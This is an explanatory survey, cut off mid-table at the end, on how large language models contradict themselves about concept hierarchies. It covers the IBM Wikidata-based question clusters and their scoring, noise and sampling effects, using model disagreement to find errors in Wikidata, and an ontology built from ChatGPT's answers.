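# Inconsistency in the conceptual knowledge of large language models

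## What counts as a contradiction about concepts

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Suppose a user asks one of these assistants whether a surgeon is a medical specialist, and it answers yes. The user then asks whether every surgeon is a medical specialist, and it answers no. At least one answer must be wrong, because if some surgeons are not medical specialists, it is not true in general that a surgeon is one. A reader can see this without knowing any medicine. Uceda-Sosa, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) use this constructed example in *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs* to illustrate what they call an inconsistency in a model's knowledge.

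Whether the two answers conflict depends on how one reads "a surgeon is a medical specialist". Everyday sentences of that form often allow exceptions, as "birds fly" does. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues treat a yes as a claim about every possible instance, and on that reading the two answers cannot both be true.

### Concepts, hierarchies and knowledge graphs

Most research on this subject treats a concept as a category and a category as the set of its instances, so the concept "surgeon" is the set of all surgeons. An is-a relation links a narrower concept to a broader one, as in "every surgeon is a medical specialist". Concepts joined by such links form a concept hierarchy, or taxonomy. This is the simplest form of an ontology, which is an explicit, machine-readable statement of a domain's concepts, their relations and the rules that hold among them. Many ontologies are stored in knowledge graphs,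 databases that store things and concepts as nodes and the relations between them as labelled links. The surgeon examples come from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph that volunteers edit.

The word "is" can express two different relations in set theory, membership and subset. Saying that a particular woman is a surgeon means that she is a member of the set of surgeons, while saying that a surgeon is a medical specialist means that the set of surgeons is a subset of the set of medical specialists. Wikidata labels these relations separately, as "instance of" and "subclass of", but its contributors do not apply the labels uniformly, and Uceda-Sosa and colleagues merge the two into a single is-a link.

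The merger causes a problem, because membership does not pass along a chain. The woman is a surgeon, and surgeon is an occupation, but she is not an occupation. Rosariou's *Using KGs to test knowledge consistency in LLMs* documents a published set of test questions. It gives a chain that runs from orthopedic surgeon through surgeon and medical specialist up to "medical occupation", and one question asks whether every kind of orthopedic surgeon is also a kind of medical occupation. A model that answers no may be reading the words carefully, but the test would count its answer as a mistake.

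### The four rules

A, B and C stand for concepts, treated as sets, and A ⊆ B means that every member of A is a member of B. Most tests rely on four rules.

1. Type inclusion: if A is-a B, then A ⊆ B. Every pediatric surgeon is a surgeon.
2. Strict inclusion: if A is-a B and the two are different concepts, then some member of B is not a member of A, written A ⊊ B. Some surgeons are not pediatric surgeons.
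3. Transitivity: if A ⊆ B and B ⊆ C, then A ⊆ C. If every pediatric surgeon is a surgeon and every surgeon is a medical specialist, then every pediatric surgeon is a medical specialist.
4. Property inheritance: if every member of B has a property and A ⊆ B, then every member of A has it. If all medical specialists must be board certified, so must all surgeons.

The listed rules are not all independent. Property inheritance is a special case of transitivity. If P is the set of all things that have the property, then inheritance means that if A ⊆ B and B ⊆ P, then A ⊆ P. Transitivity itself follows from the definition of ⊆. Only strict inclusion adds a constraint, which is that two different concepts cannot each contain the other.

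Inheritance applies only to properties that every member of a category has. Even if surgeons are numerous, orthopedic pediatric surgeons may not be. Inheritance also does not allow for exceptions or borderline members, which matter a good deal in how people use categories.

### One hierarchy worked through

Take four concepts from the medical example: orthopedic pediatric surgeon, pediatric surgeon, surgeon, medical specialist. The hierarchy states three links:

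- every orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a pediatric surgeon;
- every pediatric surgeon is a surgeon;
- every surgeon is a medical specialist.

Transitivity adds three more links: every orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a surgeon, every pediatric surgeon is a medical specialist, and every orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a medical specialist. The six links together form the deductive closure of the hierarchy, which is everything that follows from the stated links by the rules. A chain of n concepts has n − 1 stated links and n(n − 1)/2 links in its closure, so ten concepts give nine stated links and 45 in the closure. Because inclusion is strict, the reverse of every link is false. For example, not every medical specialist is a surgeon.

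The table lists some sets of answers that cannot all be true.

| Answers given together | Rule broken |
|---|---|
| Every orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a pediatric surgeon: yes. Every pediatric surgeon is a surgeon: yes. Every orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a surgeon: no. | Transitivity |
| All three stated links: yes. Every orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a medical specialist: no. | Transitivity, applied twice |
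| Every surgeon is a medical specialist: yes. Every medical specialist is a surgeon: yes. | Strict inclusion |
| Every medical specialist must be board certified: yes. Every surgeon is a medical specialist: yes. Every surgeon must be board certified: no. | Property inheritance |

If you remove any one answer from a row, the others can all be true. A contradiction therefore shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Finding all such minimal conflicts in a large set of statements is also computationally hard (NP-hard), which is why Uceda-Sosa and colleagues work with small hierarchies and a fixed list of conflicts to look for.

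The four rules don't settle some questions. An orthopedic pediatric surgeon is also an orthopedic surgeon, so the real hierarchy has a second route up to "surgeon". But the links and rules neither imply nor rule out that every pediatric surgeon is an orthopedic surgeon. To make "no" the correct answer, the test designer must also assume that any link absent from the closure is false. *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (Uceda-Sosa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists this assumption as a separate axiom. It is reasonable if the hierarchy is complete but risky if there are gaps.

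### Being right and being consistent

Answering yes or no to each of the six links in the closure gives 64 possible patterns of answers. Forty of these obey transitivity and 24 break it. Only the pattern with six yes answers matches the hierarchy, so the other 39 transitive patterns are wrong about these surgeons but contain no contradiction.

The extreme case is answering no to all six questions. These answers score zero against the hierarchy but don't contradict each other, since they would all be true if the four groups had no members in common. If five answers are correct and the only error is answering no to whether every orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a medical specialist, the set is contradictory. If the only error is instead on a stated link, such as whether every orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a pediatric surgeon, the set is consistent, because someone could be a surgeon, and therefore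 a medical specialist, without being a pediatric surgeon. Both sets have an accuracy of 83%, so the score cannot distinguish them.

Contradiction rates can mislead because some rules are easy to satisfy by chance. Coin-toss answers to three questions would satisfy transitivity seven times out of eight, because only one combination of answers violates it. Coin tosses would give matching answers to four rewordings of one question only one time in eight. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, correct for this with the score (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the probability that the model's answers satisfy the rule and c is the probability under guessing. A score of zero means no better than chance, and one means perfect. A model that satisfied transitivity with a probability of 90% would score only 0.2.

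*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) counts a rule only where the model has affirmed its "if" part, so a model cannot score well by answering no to everything.

### Error, ignorance, contradiction and noise

Research on whether models could serve as knowledge bases made these distinctions apparent. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested BERT, a Google model from 2018, and several other models of the time with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". They acknowledged that the results depended on the template. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) assembled 328 paraphrased templates for 38 relations and found that the most consistent model, BERT-large, gave matching answers for only 61.1% of paraphrase pairs.

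Elazar and colleagues give examples that show the difference between a wrong answer and a contradiction. BERT-large credited Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft under all three phrasings they show, which is false but consistent. For the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, it gave Amsterdam, Madagascar and Luxembourg, depending on the phrasing. Amsterdam is correct, and the other two answers conflict with it. As a baseline, they also scored a rule that always gives the most common answer for a relation, whatever the subject. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

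Missing knowledge is harder to observe. A model can answer a yes-or-no question even if its training text contained nothing on the matter, and if it answers no, that looks the same as a no that reflects a learned falsehood. In 2024 Uceda-Sosa and colleagues called a group of equivalent questions "incomplete" if every answer was wrong in the same direction, reasoning that the model might lack the fact. In 2025 they changed the term to "consistent disagreement", which seems better because it means only that the model's answers agree with each other and differ from the reference hierarchy, without implying whether the model or the hierarchy is wrong.

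A model can also give different answers when asked exactly the same question again, because chat systems usually choose each next word by a weighted random draw. This variation is easy to mistake for contradiction. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering yes to each of four equivalent questions, regardless of wording. If the four draws are independent, it will give a mixture of yes and no about 34% of the time.

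In their 2025 tests, Uceda-Sosa and colleagues reduce the randomness in models' answers by using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. But this can exaggerate small differences. If a model gives "yes" a 51% probability under one wording and 49% under another, its answers will be opposite. A cleaner test would sample many answers to each wording and check whether they differ more between wordings than within one.

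*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) notes that studies of whether models are coherent typically measure how much responses vary over repeated samples of the same task. A model could do well on that measure and still contradict itself by giving the same two incompatible answers every time.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its answer can also vary with that reasoning. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 12B (2025) and DeepSeek V3.2 (2025) write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. Differences between the passages accounted for about half of the variation in the answers for a given case. Two answers may therefore conflict even though each fits the reasoning written before it.

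Some incoherence is more than noise. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models' probability judgments obey the law of total probability, which requires the probability of an event to equal the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models. Persistent incoherence was item-specific and signalled that the judgments were inaccurate. That is some reason to treat a stable contradiction as a warning of error even when the correct answer is unknown.

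### Why a language model has no built-in check

In a knowledge graph, the link from surgeon to medical specialist is stored once. Software computes the closure from that link, so a question about surgeons and a question about pediatric surgeons draw on the same record. A language model has no such record and computes each answer afresh from its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the text in the prompt, so a change of wording changes the computation. An answer from an earlier conversation affects later answers only if someone puts it back into the prompt. Kassner and colleagues therefore stored past answers outside the model and used a separate program to check them for conflicts.

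The basic training method does not include this check either. It adjusts the weights to make the word that came next in a text more probable. In an example from Richardson and colleagues, training raises the probability of "alcohol" after "When driving, it is not safe to drink ___", but does not directly lower it after "When driving, it is safe to drink ___". Any consistency between the model's completions of the two sentences is a by-product of learning from a great deal of text.

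They found the by-product patchy in models that had been through this basic stage of training. On transitivity, Gemma 3 12B (2025) beat the guessing baseline on 40.4% of examples, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) on 35.2% and Qwen3 14B (2025) on 56.4%. Surprisingly, the much smaller Gemma 3 270M beat it on 81.0%. Part of the reason is that the larger models gave relatively more probability to specific facts, such as "a golden retriever is a dog", than to the broader facts that follow from them, such as "a golden retriever is a mammal". This may simply reflect good prediction of how people write, and Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Their measure also uses the probabilities of single words, which are quite different from an assistant's answer to a direct question.

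The lack of a built-in check does not determine how often models contradict themselves. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 16 differently framed prompts about each of several hundred cases, drawn from kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the forecasting of social science experiments. A single inferred degree of belief per case predicted the answers well across framings for the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra (2026), but much less reliably for weaker ones. Because these were judgments about individual uncertain cases, they do not show whether the same models would be consistent about hierarchies of concepts, such as the one surgeons belong to. They are still evidence against assuming that a system trained to predict text must contradict itself constantly.

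## Yes-or-no questions generated from a concept hierarchy

To test whether a model is consistent about a hierarchy, a researcher has to ask about the same link in more than one way. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, did this for BERT by changing singular sentences to plural. They gave the model sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "Robins are ___" and recorded which of nine categories, including bird, fish, tree and vehicle, it ranked first. Over 576 test items, BERT chose the right category for 67.5% of the singular sentences and 44.1% of the plural ones, but got both right for only 36.6%. It ranked "vehicle" first for "A car is a ___" but "trees" first for "Cars are ___". BERT had scored 100% in the singular on an older set of 18 nouns, so a small test with one wording had made its knowledge look much more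 reliable than it was.

Uceda-Sosa and colleagues at IBM turned this kind of check into a general procedure that automatically generates the questions from a Wikidata hierarchy. They applied it to nine models in 2024 and eleven in 2025. Rajan, Soremekun and Chattopadhyay describe a similar tool in *Knowledge-based Consistency Testing of Large Language Models*. They ran it on Falcon, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all from 2022 and 2023, and 19.2% of its test inputs produced errors.

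### Building the questions

The 2025 version of the IBM procedure has six steps.

1. A person chooses a top concept (such as "dish"), one property (such as having certain ingredients) and 10 to 20 narrow concepts from the bottom of the hierarchy. A program retrieves the part of Wikidata that connects them.
2. The program computes the deductive closure. It also adds false links between concepts that the closure leaves unconnected.
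3. Several language models write different wordings of the question whether an A is a B.
4. The program takes the wordings that the models agree are equivalent and fills in real concepts from the hierarchy.
5. The models check whether the completed questions still mean the same thing.
6. The program groups the questions into clusters. According to the hierarchy, every question in a cluster has the same correct answer, either yes or no.

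Steps 3 to 5 use the models because a wording that works in one domain may fail in another. For example, "Is every orthopedic surgeon a surgeon?" is ordinary English, but "Is every algebra a mathematics?" is not. In 2024 the IBM researchers had used four fixed wordings and picked their false links from concepts far apart in the hierarchy, such as surgeon and hypnotherapist.

### Five kinds of cluster

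The examples in this table come from Rosariou's description of the published question set.

| Kind of cluster | Example | Correct answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Is "orthopedic pediatric surgeon" a type of "orthopedic surgeon"? | Yes | 4 |
| Inverse | Is "orthopedic surgeon" a subconcept of "orthopedic pediatric surgeon"? | No | 4 |
| Negative | Is "orthopedic pediatric surgeon" a subconcept of "dermatologist"? | No | 4 |
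| Path | Is "orthopedic surgeon" a type of "surgeon"? Of "medical specialist"? Of "medical occupation"? | Yes | 12 |
| Property | Is "orthopedic surgeon" a type of "surgeon"? Do surgeons work in the field of surgery? Do orthopedic surgeons? | Yes | 8 |

Positive, inverse and negative clusters each test a single link in four wordings. The questions are whether A is a "type of" B, whether it is a "subconcept of" B, whether it is a "subcategory" of B, and whether every kind of A is also a kind of B. The example path cluster has four such questions for each of three links. Property clusters combine four questions about a link with four about the property.

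Each cluster counts as consistent agreement, consistent disagreement or, if the answers are mixed, inconsistent. A single differing answer makes a cluster inconsistent, whatever its size.

This scoring is fair for single-link clusters, provided that the four wordings are equivalent, but it is stricter than logic requires for path and property clusters. All twelve questions in the example path cluster are about orthopedic surgeons. A model could answer that they are surgeons and medical specialists but not medical occupations without contradiction, because the cluster has no question about whether every medical specialist is a medical occupation. (The 2025 paper describes path clusters that include the intermediate links.) A property cluster contains all three statements needed for a contradiction, but only one of the six possible mixtures of yes and no breaks the inheritance rule. The other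 five contain an error but no contradiction.

Rosariou lists 1,184 positive, 1,167 inverse, 3,513 negative, 575 path and 452 property clusters. (These counts include more clusters for music genres and software than the 2025 paper gives.) The correct answer is no in about 68% of the clusters. A model that always answered no would never be inconsistent, but it would show consistent disagreement on the other 32%. A low inconsistency rate is therefore informative only if consistent disagreement is also low.

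### Nine models in 2024

In 2024 Uceda-Sosa and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, on 119 clusters about medical specialists. The set had 15 positive, 15 inverse, 66 negative, 12 path and 11 property clusters. The prompt included 11 sample questions.

The table converts their percentages back into numbers of clusters.

| Model | Mixed single-link clusters (of 96) | Mixed path clusters (of 12) | Mixed property clusters (of 11) | Uniformly wrong single-link clusters | Overall rate in the paper |
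|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (2022) | 39 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 41.18% |
| Flan-T5-XXL (2022) | 34 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 34.45% |
| Flan-UL2 (2023) | 25 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 32.77% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base version (2023) | 31 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 31.93% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat (2023) | 22 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 26.89% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (2023) | 22 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 25.21% |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 17 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 19.33% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat (2023) | 13 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 15.97% |
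| Mistral 7B Instruct (2023) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 9.24% |

The paper calls the last column inconsistency, but the figures add up only if that column also includes clusters in which every answer is wrong. Without those clusters, the highest rate falls from 41.18% to 37.8%, while the lowest stays at 9.24%.

Larger models did not always do better. The best model had 7 billion parameters (trained numbers), Llama 2 13B did better than Llama 2 70B, and the largest model, Falcon 180B, came third. Training may have mattered more than size. The version of Mixtral 8x7B that Mistral had trained to follow instructions did better than the base version, but the base version was a compressed copy, which may have hurt its results.

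Uceda-Sosa and colleagues conclude that property inheritance was the hardest rule, since every model failed on at least four of the 11 clusters (36%) that tested it. If those 11 were a random sample of possible inheritance questions, four failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 15% to 65%. The clusters that tested paths and properties were also longer. The whole set had 584 questions, so if each single-link cluster had four, the other 23 clusters averaged nearly nine, which gave each model about twice as many chances per cluster to make a mistake.

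Seven of the nine models failed exactly four property clusters, which is also odd because the models otherwise differ so much. They may all have failed the same four, perhaps because of how those questions were worded, but the totals don't show which clusters each model failed.

A smaller test used 84 clusters about a chain of financial concepts ending in home equity loans. Mistral 7B was again the most consistent, with one mixed cluster (1.2%), and Flan-T5-XXL was the least, with 25 (29.8%). The IBM researchers warn that these results may not be statistically significant. In the medical test, they found that adding missed facts to the prompt reduced contradictions. The same models made mistakes when applying simple policies to the medical specialists.

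### Eight domains in 2025

The 2025 experiment was about fifty times larger. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues generated over 6,000 clusters, with more than 30,000 questions, in eight domains: academic disciplines, dishes, financial products, home appliances, medical occupations, music genres, natural disasters and software. They ran them on eleven open-weight models that came out between December 2023 and early 2025:

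- DeepSeek V2.5, V3 and R1;
- Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B;
- IBM's own Granite 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, each with 8 billion parameters;
- Mistral Large (the July 2024 version), Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B.

About 10% of clusters were inconsistent, though the paper's conclusion gives a slightly lower range of 7–10%. Every model gave some contradictory answers, and neither larger models nor newer versions did clearly better. Software was among the more reliable domains, and music genres was by far the worst.

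Both experiments tested Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. In 2024 it gave mixed answers on 28 of 119 clusters, or 23.5%. If the general 2025 figure of about 10% also holds for this model, its rate fell by more than half although its weights had not changed. The drop would then have to come from the test's new domains, wordings or prompts. This is a good reason not to treat the difference between the 2024 and 2025 rates as progress between generations of models.

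Consistent disagreement occurred in about 2% of clusters overall and in less than 6% for every combination of model and domain, so the models were not getting their consistency by answering no to everything. In about 85% of the disagreements, the models denied a link that Wikidata contains, and in the rest they asserted one that it lacks. Because no is the correct answer for most clusters, these percentages understate how much more likely the models were to deny a true link than to assert a false one. By Rosariou's counts, they would have uniformly denied about 5% of the true links and uniformly asserted only about 0.4% of the false ones.

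The 2025 paper reports results by model and domain but not by kind of cluster, so they can't be used to check the 2024 study's most striking claim, that property inheritance is harder than the other rules. Neither experiment included a closed model such as GPT or Claude.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published results on these question sets for any 2026 model. Newer work on conceptual consistency uses other methods. For example, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) has a model judge whether its own earlier output fits a concept.

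### What a rate of 10% means

A rate of 10% means that one in ten clusters, not one in ten questions, received contradictory answers. A small proportion of stray answers can make many clusters inconsistent.

Suppose that each answer in a cluster independently has probability p of being the model's usual answer and 1 − p of being the opposite. A cluster of n questions is uniform if all n answers are the usual one or all n are the opposite, so it is mixed with probability

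1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With four questions, this equals 10% when p is about 97.4%, which means that only about 2.6% of answers are stray. Keeping the same error rate and changing only the length of the cluster gives the following:

| Questions in the cluster | Probability of a mixture when 2.6% of answers are stray |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10% |
| 6 | 15% |
| 8 | 19% |
| 12 | 27% |

This is an illustration, not an estimate from the models' answers. But the effect matters for music genres, which had the longest clusters, averaging 6.09 questions, and the most inconsistency. A model equally reliable in every domain would look about 50% more inconsistent on music than on a domain with four questions per cluster. The IBM researchers acknowledged a version of this effect in 2024, writing that more wordings would probably make the models look more inconsistent. A measure based on pairs of answers, like the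 one Elazar and colleagues used for BERT, would avoid the problem because the expected share of mismatched pairs does not grow with the number of questions.

Part of the conclusion holds even if errors aren't independent. A mixed cluster of four answers contains one or two minority answers, so if 10% of clusters of four are mixed, between 2.5% and 5% of all answers are minority answers.

Easy questions, on the other hand, may lower the overall rate of inconsistency. About half the clusters in Rosariou's list are negative, such as the one about whether an orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a dermatologist. If models were never inconsistent on those, an overall rate of 10% would mean a rate of about 20% on the rest.

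Some evidence on independence comes from current models, though it doesn't concern concepts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 136 families of four simple prompts, such as counting objects in a picture or reordering a string of letters. The prompts in a family pose the same kind of task with different names, order or layout. If a model failed because it lacked an ability, it should fail whole families together. Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) had an average probability of 93.8% of getting a prompt right four times in a row. If failures on the four prompts were independent, it would get all sixteen attempts right in 77.4% of families, and the actual figure was 80.5%. Across the twelve best models, the actual figure was only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points higher than independence predicts.

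Small error rates therefore compounded much as in the formula. GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) answered 97.8% of questions correctly but completed only 92.4% of families without a mistake. For Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), the figures were 91.2% and 63.0%. Refusals accounted for 4.4 percentage points of its shortfall in families.

These numbers don't measure how often models contradict themselves on hierarchies. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, more than half of the prompts involve images, and the correct answer can differ between prompts in the same family. A model's errors should overlap more across different wordings of a single is-a question than across the prompts in a family, since a model that has never learned a link is likely to get every wording wrong.

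Kelly and colleagues also found that different models tend to fail the same prompt. In 83 of the 122 families where at least two models failed, a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failed attempts. If the IBM clusters behave the same way, many of the stray answers may come from a few awkward questions. Counting the stray answers for each wording would be an easy way to check.

### Using disagreement to find errors in the graph

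Wikidata is an imperfect standard, so a link that several models reject may itself be wrong. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues used their 2025 results to look for such links. Consistent disagreement was too rare to identify a bad domain, so they measured how often the models' individual answers contradicted each link, whether or not the cluster was consistent.

In music genres the disagreement was heavily concentrated, with 100 links accounting for 48.8% of it. Most of these links belonged to three areas: English folk and country music, jamgrass (a blend of bluegrass and jam-band music), and Christmas genres such as carols and hymns. People also disagree about such categories. Some Wikidata contributors treat "country music" as another name for folk music, while others mean a particular North American genre. A model that gives mixed answers about country music may be switching between these two meanings,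 in which case its answers don't actually contradict each other.

Taking the closure spreads any error in the graph. Peng, Bonald and Alam (2024), in *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models*, found a chain from city through spatial entity and geometric object to mathematical object. If the faulty step is the one from spatial entity to geometric object, then four of the six links in the closure are false, including the link from city to mathematical object. A path cluster built on this chain would require a model to agree that every kind of city is a kind of mathematical object. A model that answered yes for "spatial entity" and, sensibly, no for "mathematical object" would count as inconsistent.

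Structural problems are common in Wikidata. Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, sampled entities from six domains in a July 2024 copy of the graph. They found problems in at least 40% of the sample in most domains, and in 80% to nearly 100% in fields such as genetics and geography. But their strict standard flagged anything that Wikidata treats as both an instance and a class, and they argue against calling every such case an error, since many real concepts have several aspects. The percentages therefore don't show how many of the is-a links in the IBM questions are false. Still, the IBM procedure merges the instance-of and subclass-of relations, so it takes in this confusion between instances and classes.

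In 2024, Peng and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B Instruct to edit a concept hierarchy. They asked the model about each link, then cut, merged or kept the classes according to its answer. The model occasionally contradicted itself within a single reply. For example, it correctly explained that an input device is a type of physical interface, but then answered that physical interface is a subclass of input device.

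Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026), in *WiCleanData*, reduced the dependence on one model and one answer. For each link from A to B in a May 2026 copy of Wikidata, they asked three models from 2025 (Mistral Small 24B, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B) whether A is a subclass of B and whether B is a subclass of A. The two answers give four possible verdicts:

| A is a subclass of B | B is a subclass of A | Verdict on the link |
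|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Correct |
| Yes | Yes | The classes are equivalent and should be merged |
| No | Yes | The link points the wrong way |
| No | No | The link should be cut |

The final verdict follows the majority of the models. This approach removed a link from "video work" to "video recording", which Wikidata defines as a technique. Because of that link, every film had been classified as a kind of condition. The approach also merged "goods and services" into "product". In the IBM test, a model that accepted a link like the one between those two in both directions would be marked wrong on the inverse cluster, even if the real fault was Wikidata having two entries for one concept.

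Voting has limits as a way of finding the truth. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts. The models may also share a popular usage that specialists would reject. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the 2026 method is also weak because it examines links one at a time. The models correctly accepted that a book is a communications medium, yet the cleaned hierarchy still made "book" a subclass of "state" through a longer path. Disagreement is more useful for helping a human editor decide where to look, which is mainly how the IBM researchers propose to use it.

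### Disputed assumptions

In the 2024 test, yes meant that a claim held for every possible instance of a concept. The correct answer to "Is a surgeon a hypnotherapist?" is therefore no, because not every surgeon is a hypnotherapist, even though a person can be both. Counting every missing link as false could still cause errors where Wikidata has gaps. But in 2025 the models uniformly asserted a missing link in only about 0.3% of clusters, so gaps were probably not a large source of disagreement.

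The treatment of hedged answers is harder to defend. In 2024, Uceda-Sosa and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B Instruct whether an orthopedic pediatric surgeon is an infection control physician. It replied that such a surgeon might work in infection control but that this was not the primary field. The researchers concede that the reply is technically correct, but they scored it as inconsistent because they were testing consistency rather than knowledge, and the model had answered a plain no to dozens of similar questions, such as whether the same surgeon is a hepatologist.

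But the questions about hepatologists concern a different link, and saying "possibly" about one specialty does not contradict saying "no" about another. The model failed to answer yes or no as instructed, which is a different fault from contradicting itself. The 2025 paper more cautiously notes that a hedge may express uncertainty rather than a gap in knowledge. A fairer test would accept "it depends" and check whether the model gave that answer under every wording.

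Models both wrote the 2025 wordings and judged them equivalent, which could bias the results in either direction. Discarding wordings on which the models disagree should make them look more consistent than they would be with ordinary users. But some of the surviving questions are quite unnatural. Few people ask whether one thing is "a subconcept of" another, and a model might treat that phrase as a technical term with a narrower meaning than "type of", and so answer the two questions differently.

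The IBM researchers acknowledge that the models' training may bias the wordings, especially in specialized fields, and suggest having people check them. To support their method, they point out that models answered consistently and correctly about 90% of the time. This is good evidence that most of the questions make sense, but it is little evidence about the clusters with mixed answers, where a bad wording would show up.

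The 2025 paper suggests that the inconsistencies are deeply rooted in training data and in the architecture of current models, because neither size nor version made a clear difference. But the IBM experiments did not vary the training data or the architecture while holding other things fixed. Faulty questions could produce the same pattern, since models of every size might fail at similar rates on clusters that contain an ambiguous concept, a false link or unnatural wording. Separating these explanations would require removing the suspect clusters and checking whether the differences between models grew.

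Looking inside the models could also help. In *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) copied parts of the internal activity that one concept produced in Qwen3 4B and 8B (2025) into the processing of another. This could change which broader category the model named, but it also disturbed some other facts the model gave about the concept. The experiment doesn't explain contradictions because it used only prompts that the models already answered correctly, but the same technique could be applied to a link that a model accepts under one wording and rejects under another.

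## Ontologies built from a model's own answers

Questions generated from a hierarchy can only expose contradictions about links that the test designer chose to include. The alternative is to question a model at length without an answer key, record what its answers imply, and look for conflicts. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, argue for open-ended questioning because prepared tests suffer from "availability bias", revealing a model's knowledge only on topics the experimenter thought of.

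### A case study of ChatGPT

In *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, Köhler and Neuhaus (2024) built a top-level ontology by hand from the answers of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 (2022). A top-level ontology is the small set of very general categories, such as object and process, under which everything else falls. Köhler and Neuhaus don't assume that the model stores one. They count a text as committed to a category if it logically entails that things of that category exist. An ontology of the text is then a set of statements about how those categories relate, which should conflict with the text as little as possible.

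When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly for its most general categories, it listed ones from the philosophical literature, which were not necessarily those that turned up in its other answers. So they asked about ordinary things instead. For example, when asked how a monkey differs from a hammer, ChatGPT contrasted a living organism with an inanimate object. They then used these categories in follow-up questions, such as whether shadows are inanimate objects. They varied the wording and kept only the categories that came up consistently.

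The resulting taxonomy has "entity" at the top and three categories below it:

- concrete entities, which are either objects (natural or artificial) or occurrences (such as actions);
- abstract entities, which include concepts, values, processes and characteristics;
- features, which describe particular things and can be concrete or abstract.

Much of this ontology would look familiar to a philosopher, but some of it is odd. ChatGPT classified a kickflip as an action and therefore concrete, but a skateboard ride as a process and therefore abstract, even though it also described processes as made up of actions.

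Köhler and Neuhaus call one recurring problem "ontological overload", in which a single thing is put in categories that should exclude each other. ChatGPT treated a coin as both concrete and abstract, whereas an ontology would separate the piece of metal from the value it represents. The problem stems from ambiguous words. An ontology of cattle needs one term for cows as a kind of animal and another for female cattle, but a language model uses "cow" for both and relies on context.

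ChatGPT also gave inconsistent answers. When asked exactly the same question in two conversations, it classified a shadow as a concrete entity in one and denied this in the other. It sometimes called litter an artifact and sometimes not. It classified glaciers as objects in one conversation and as occurrences in another, but never as both in the same conversation. Within a single session, it said that national flags have both physical and abstract characteristics, then that a national flag is physical and not abstract. Some of the inconsistency seemed to come from higher in the hierarchy. Shadows fall under phenomena, which ChatGPT also classified as concrete on some occasions and abstract on others.

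The two answers about flags may not contradict each other, because "a national flag" can mean a piece of cloth or a design. Köhler and Neuhaus notice a similar difference in the answers about the shadow, where one seems to use "entity" for anything at all and the other only for objects. But they warn against reading intentions into generated text and attribute the difference to chance. Both explanations could be right, because random sampling of words may determine which sense an answer uses.

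The study reports that most answers were stable under rewording but gives no counts, and it builds the taxonomy from the stable answers. It is therefore good evidence of the kinds of conflict that one early model produced, but not of their frequency.

### Learning an ontology from yes-or-no answers

In *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models*, Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to ask the questions. Their method comes from learning theory, where a learner reconstructs a hidden ontology by questioning a teacher. Here the teacher is a language model. The learner starts with a vocabulary but no links between its terms, and writes its ontology in EL, a simple logical language common in medicine. EL can express statements such as "every alga is a plant" and "every conifer bears some cone".

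1. The program asks about every pair of concepts, in the form "Can algae be considered a subcategory of plant?", and records the links that the model accepts.
2. It generates a random sample of further statements and asks the model whether each is true.
3. If the model accepts a statement that the ontology doesn't yet imply, the program asks more questions to find the most informative short version of it, and adds that.
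4. It repeats the sampling until it finds no more disagreements.

For a vocabulary of 17 animal concepts and four relations, each sample had 542 statements.

The teacher can go wrong in three ways, which this constructed example illustrates.

| Error | Example | Can the answers all be true together? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a false statement | Every carnivore is a mammal: yes. | Yes |
| Rejecting a true statement | Every crocodile is a carnivore: no. | Yes |
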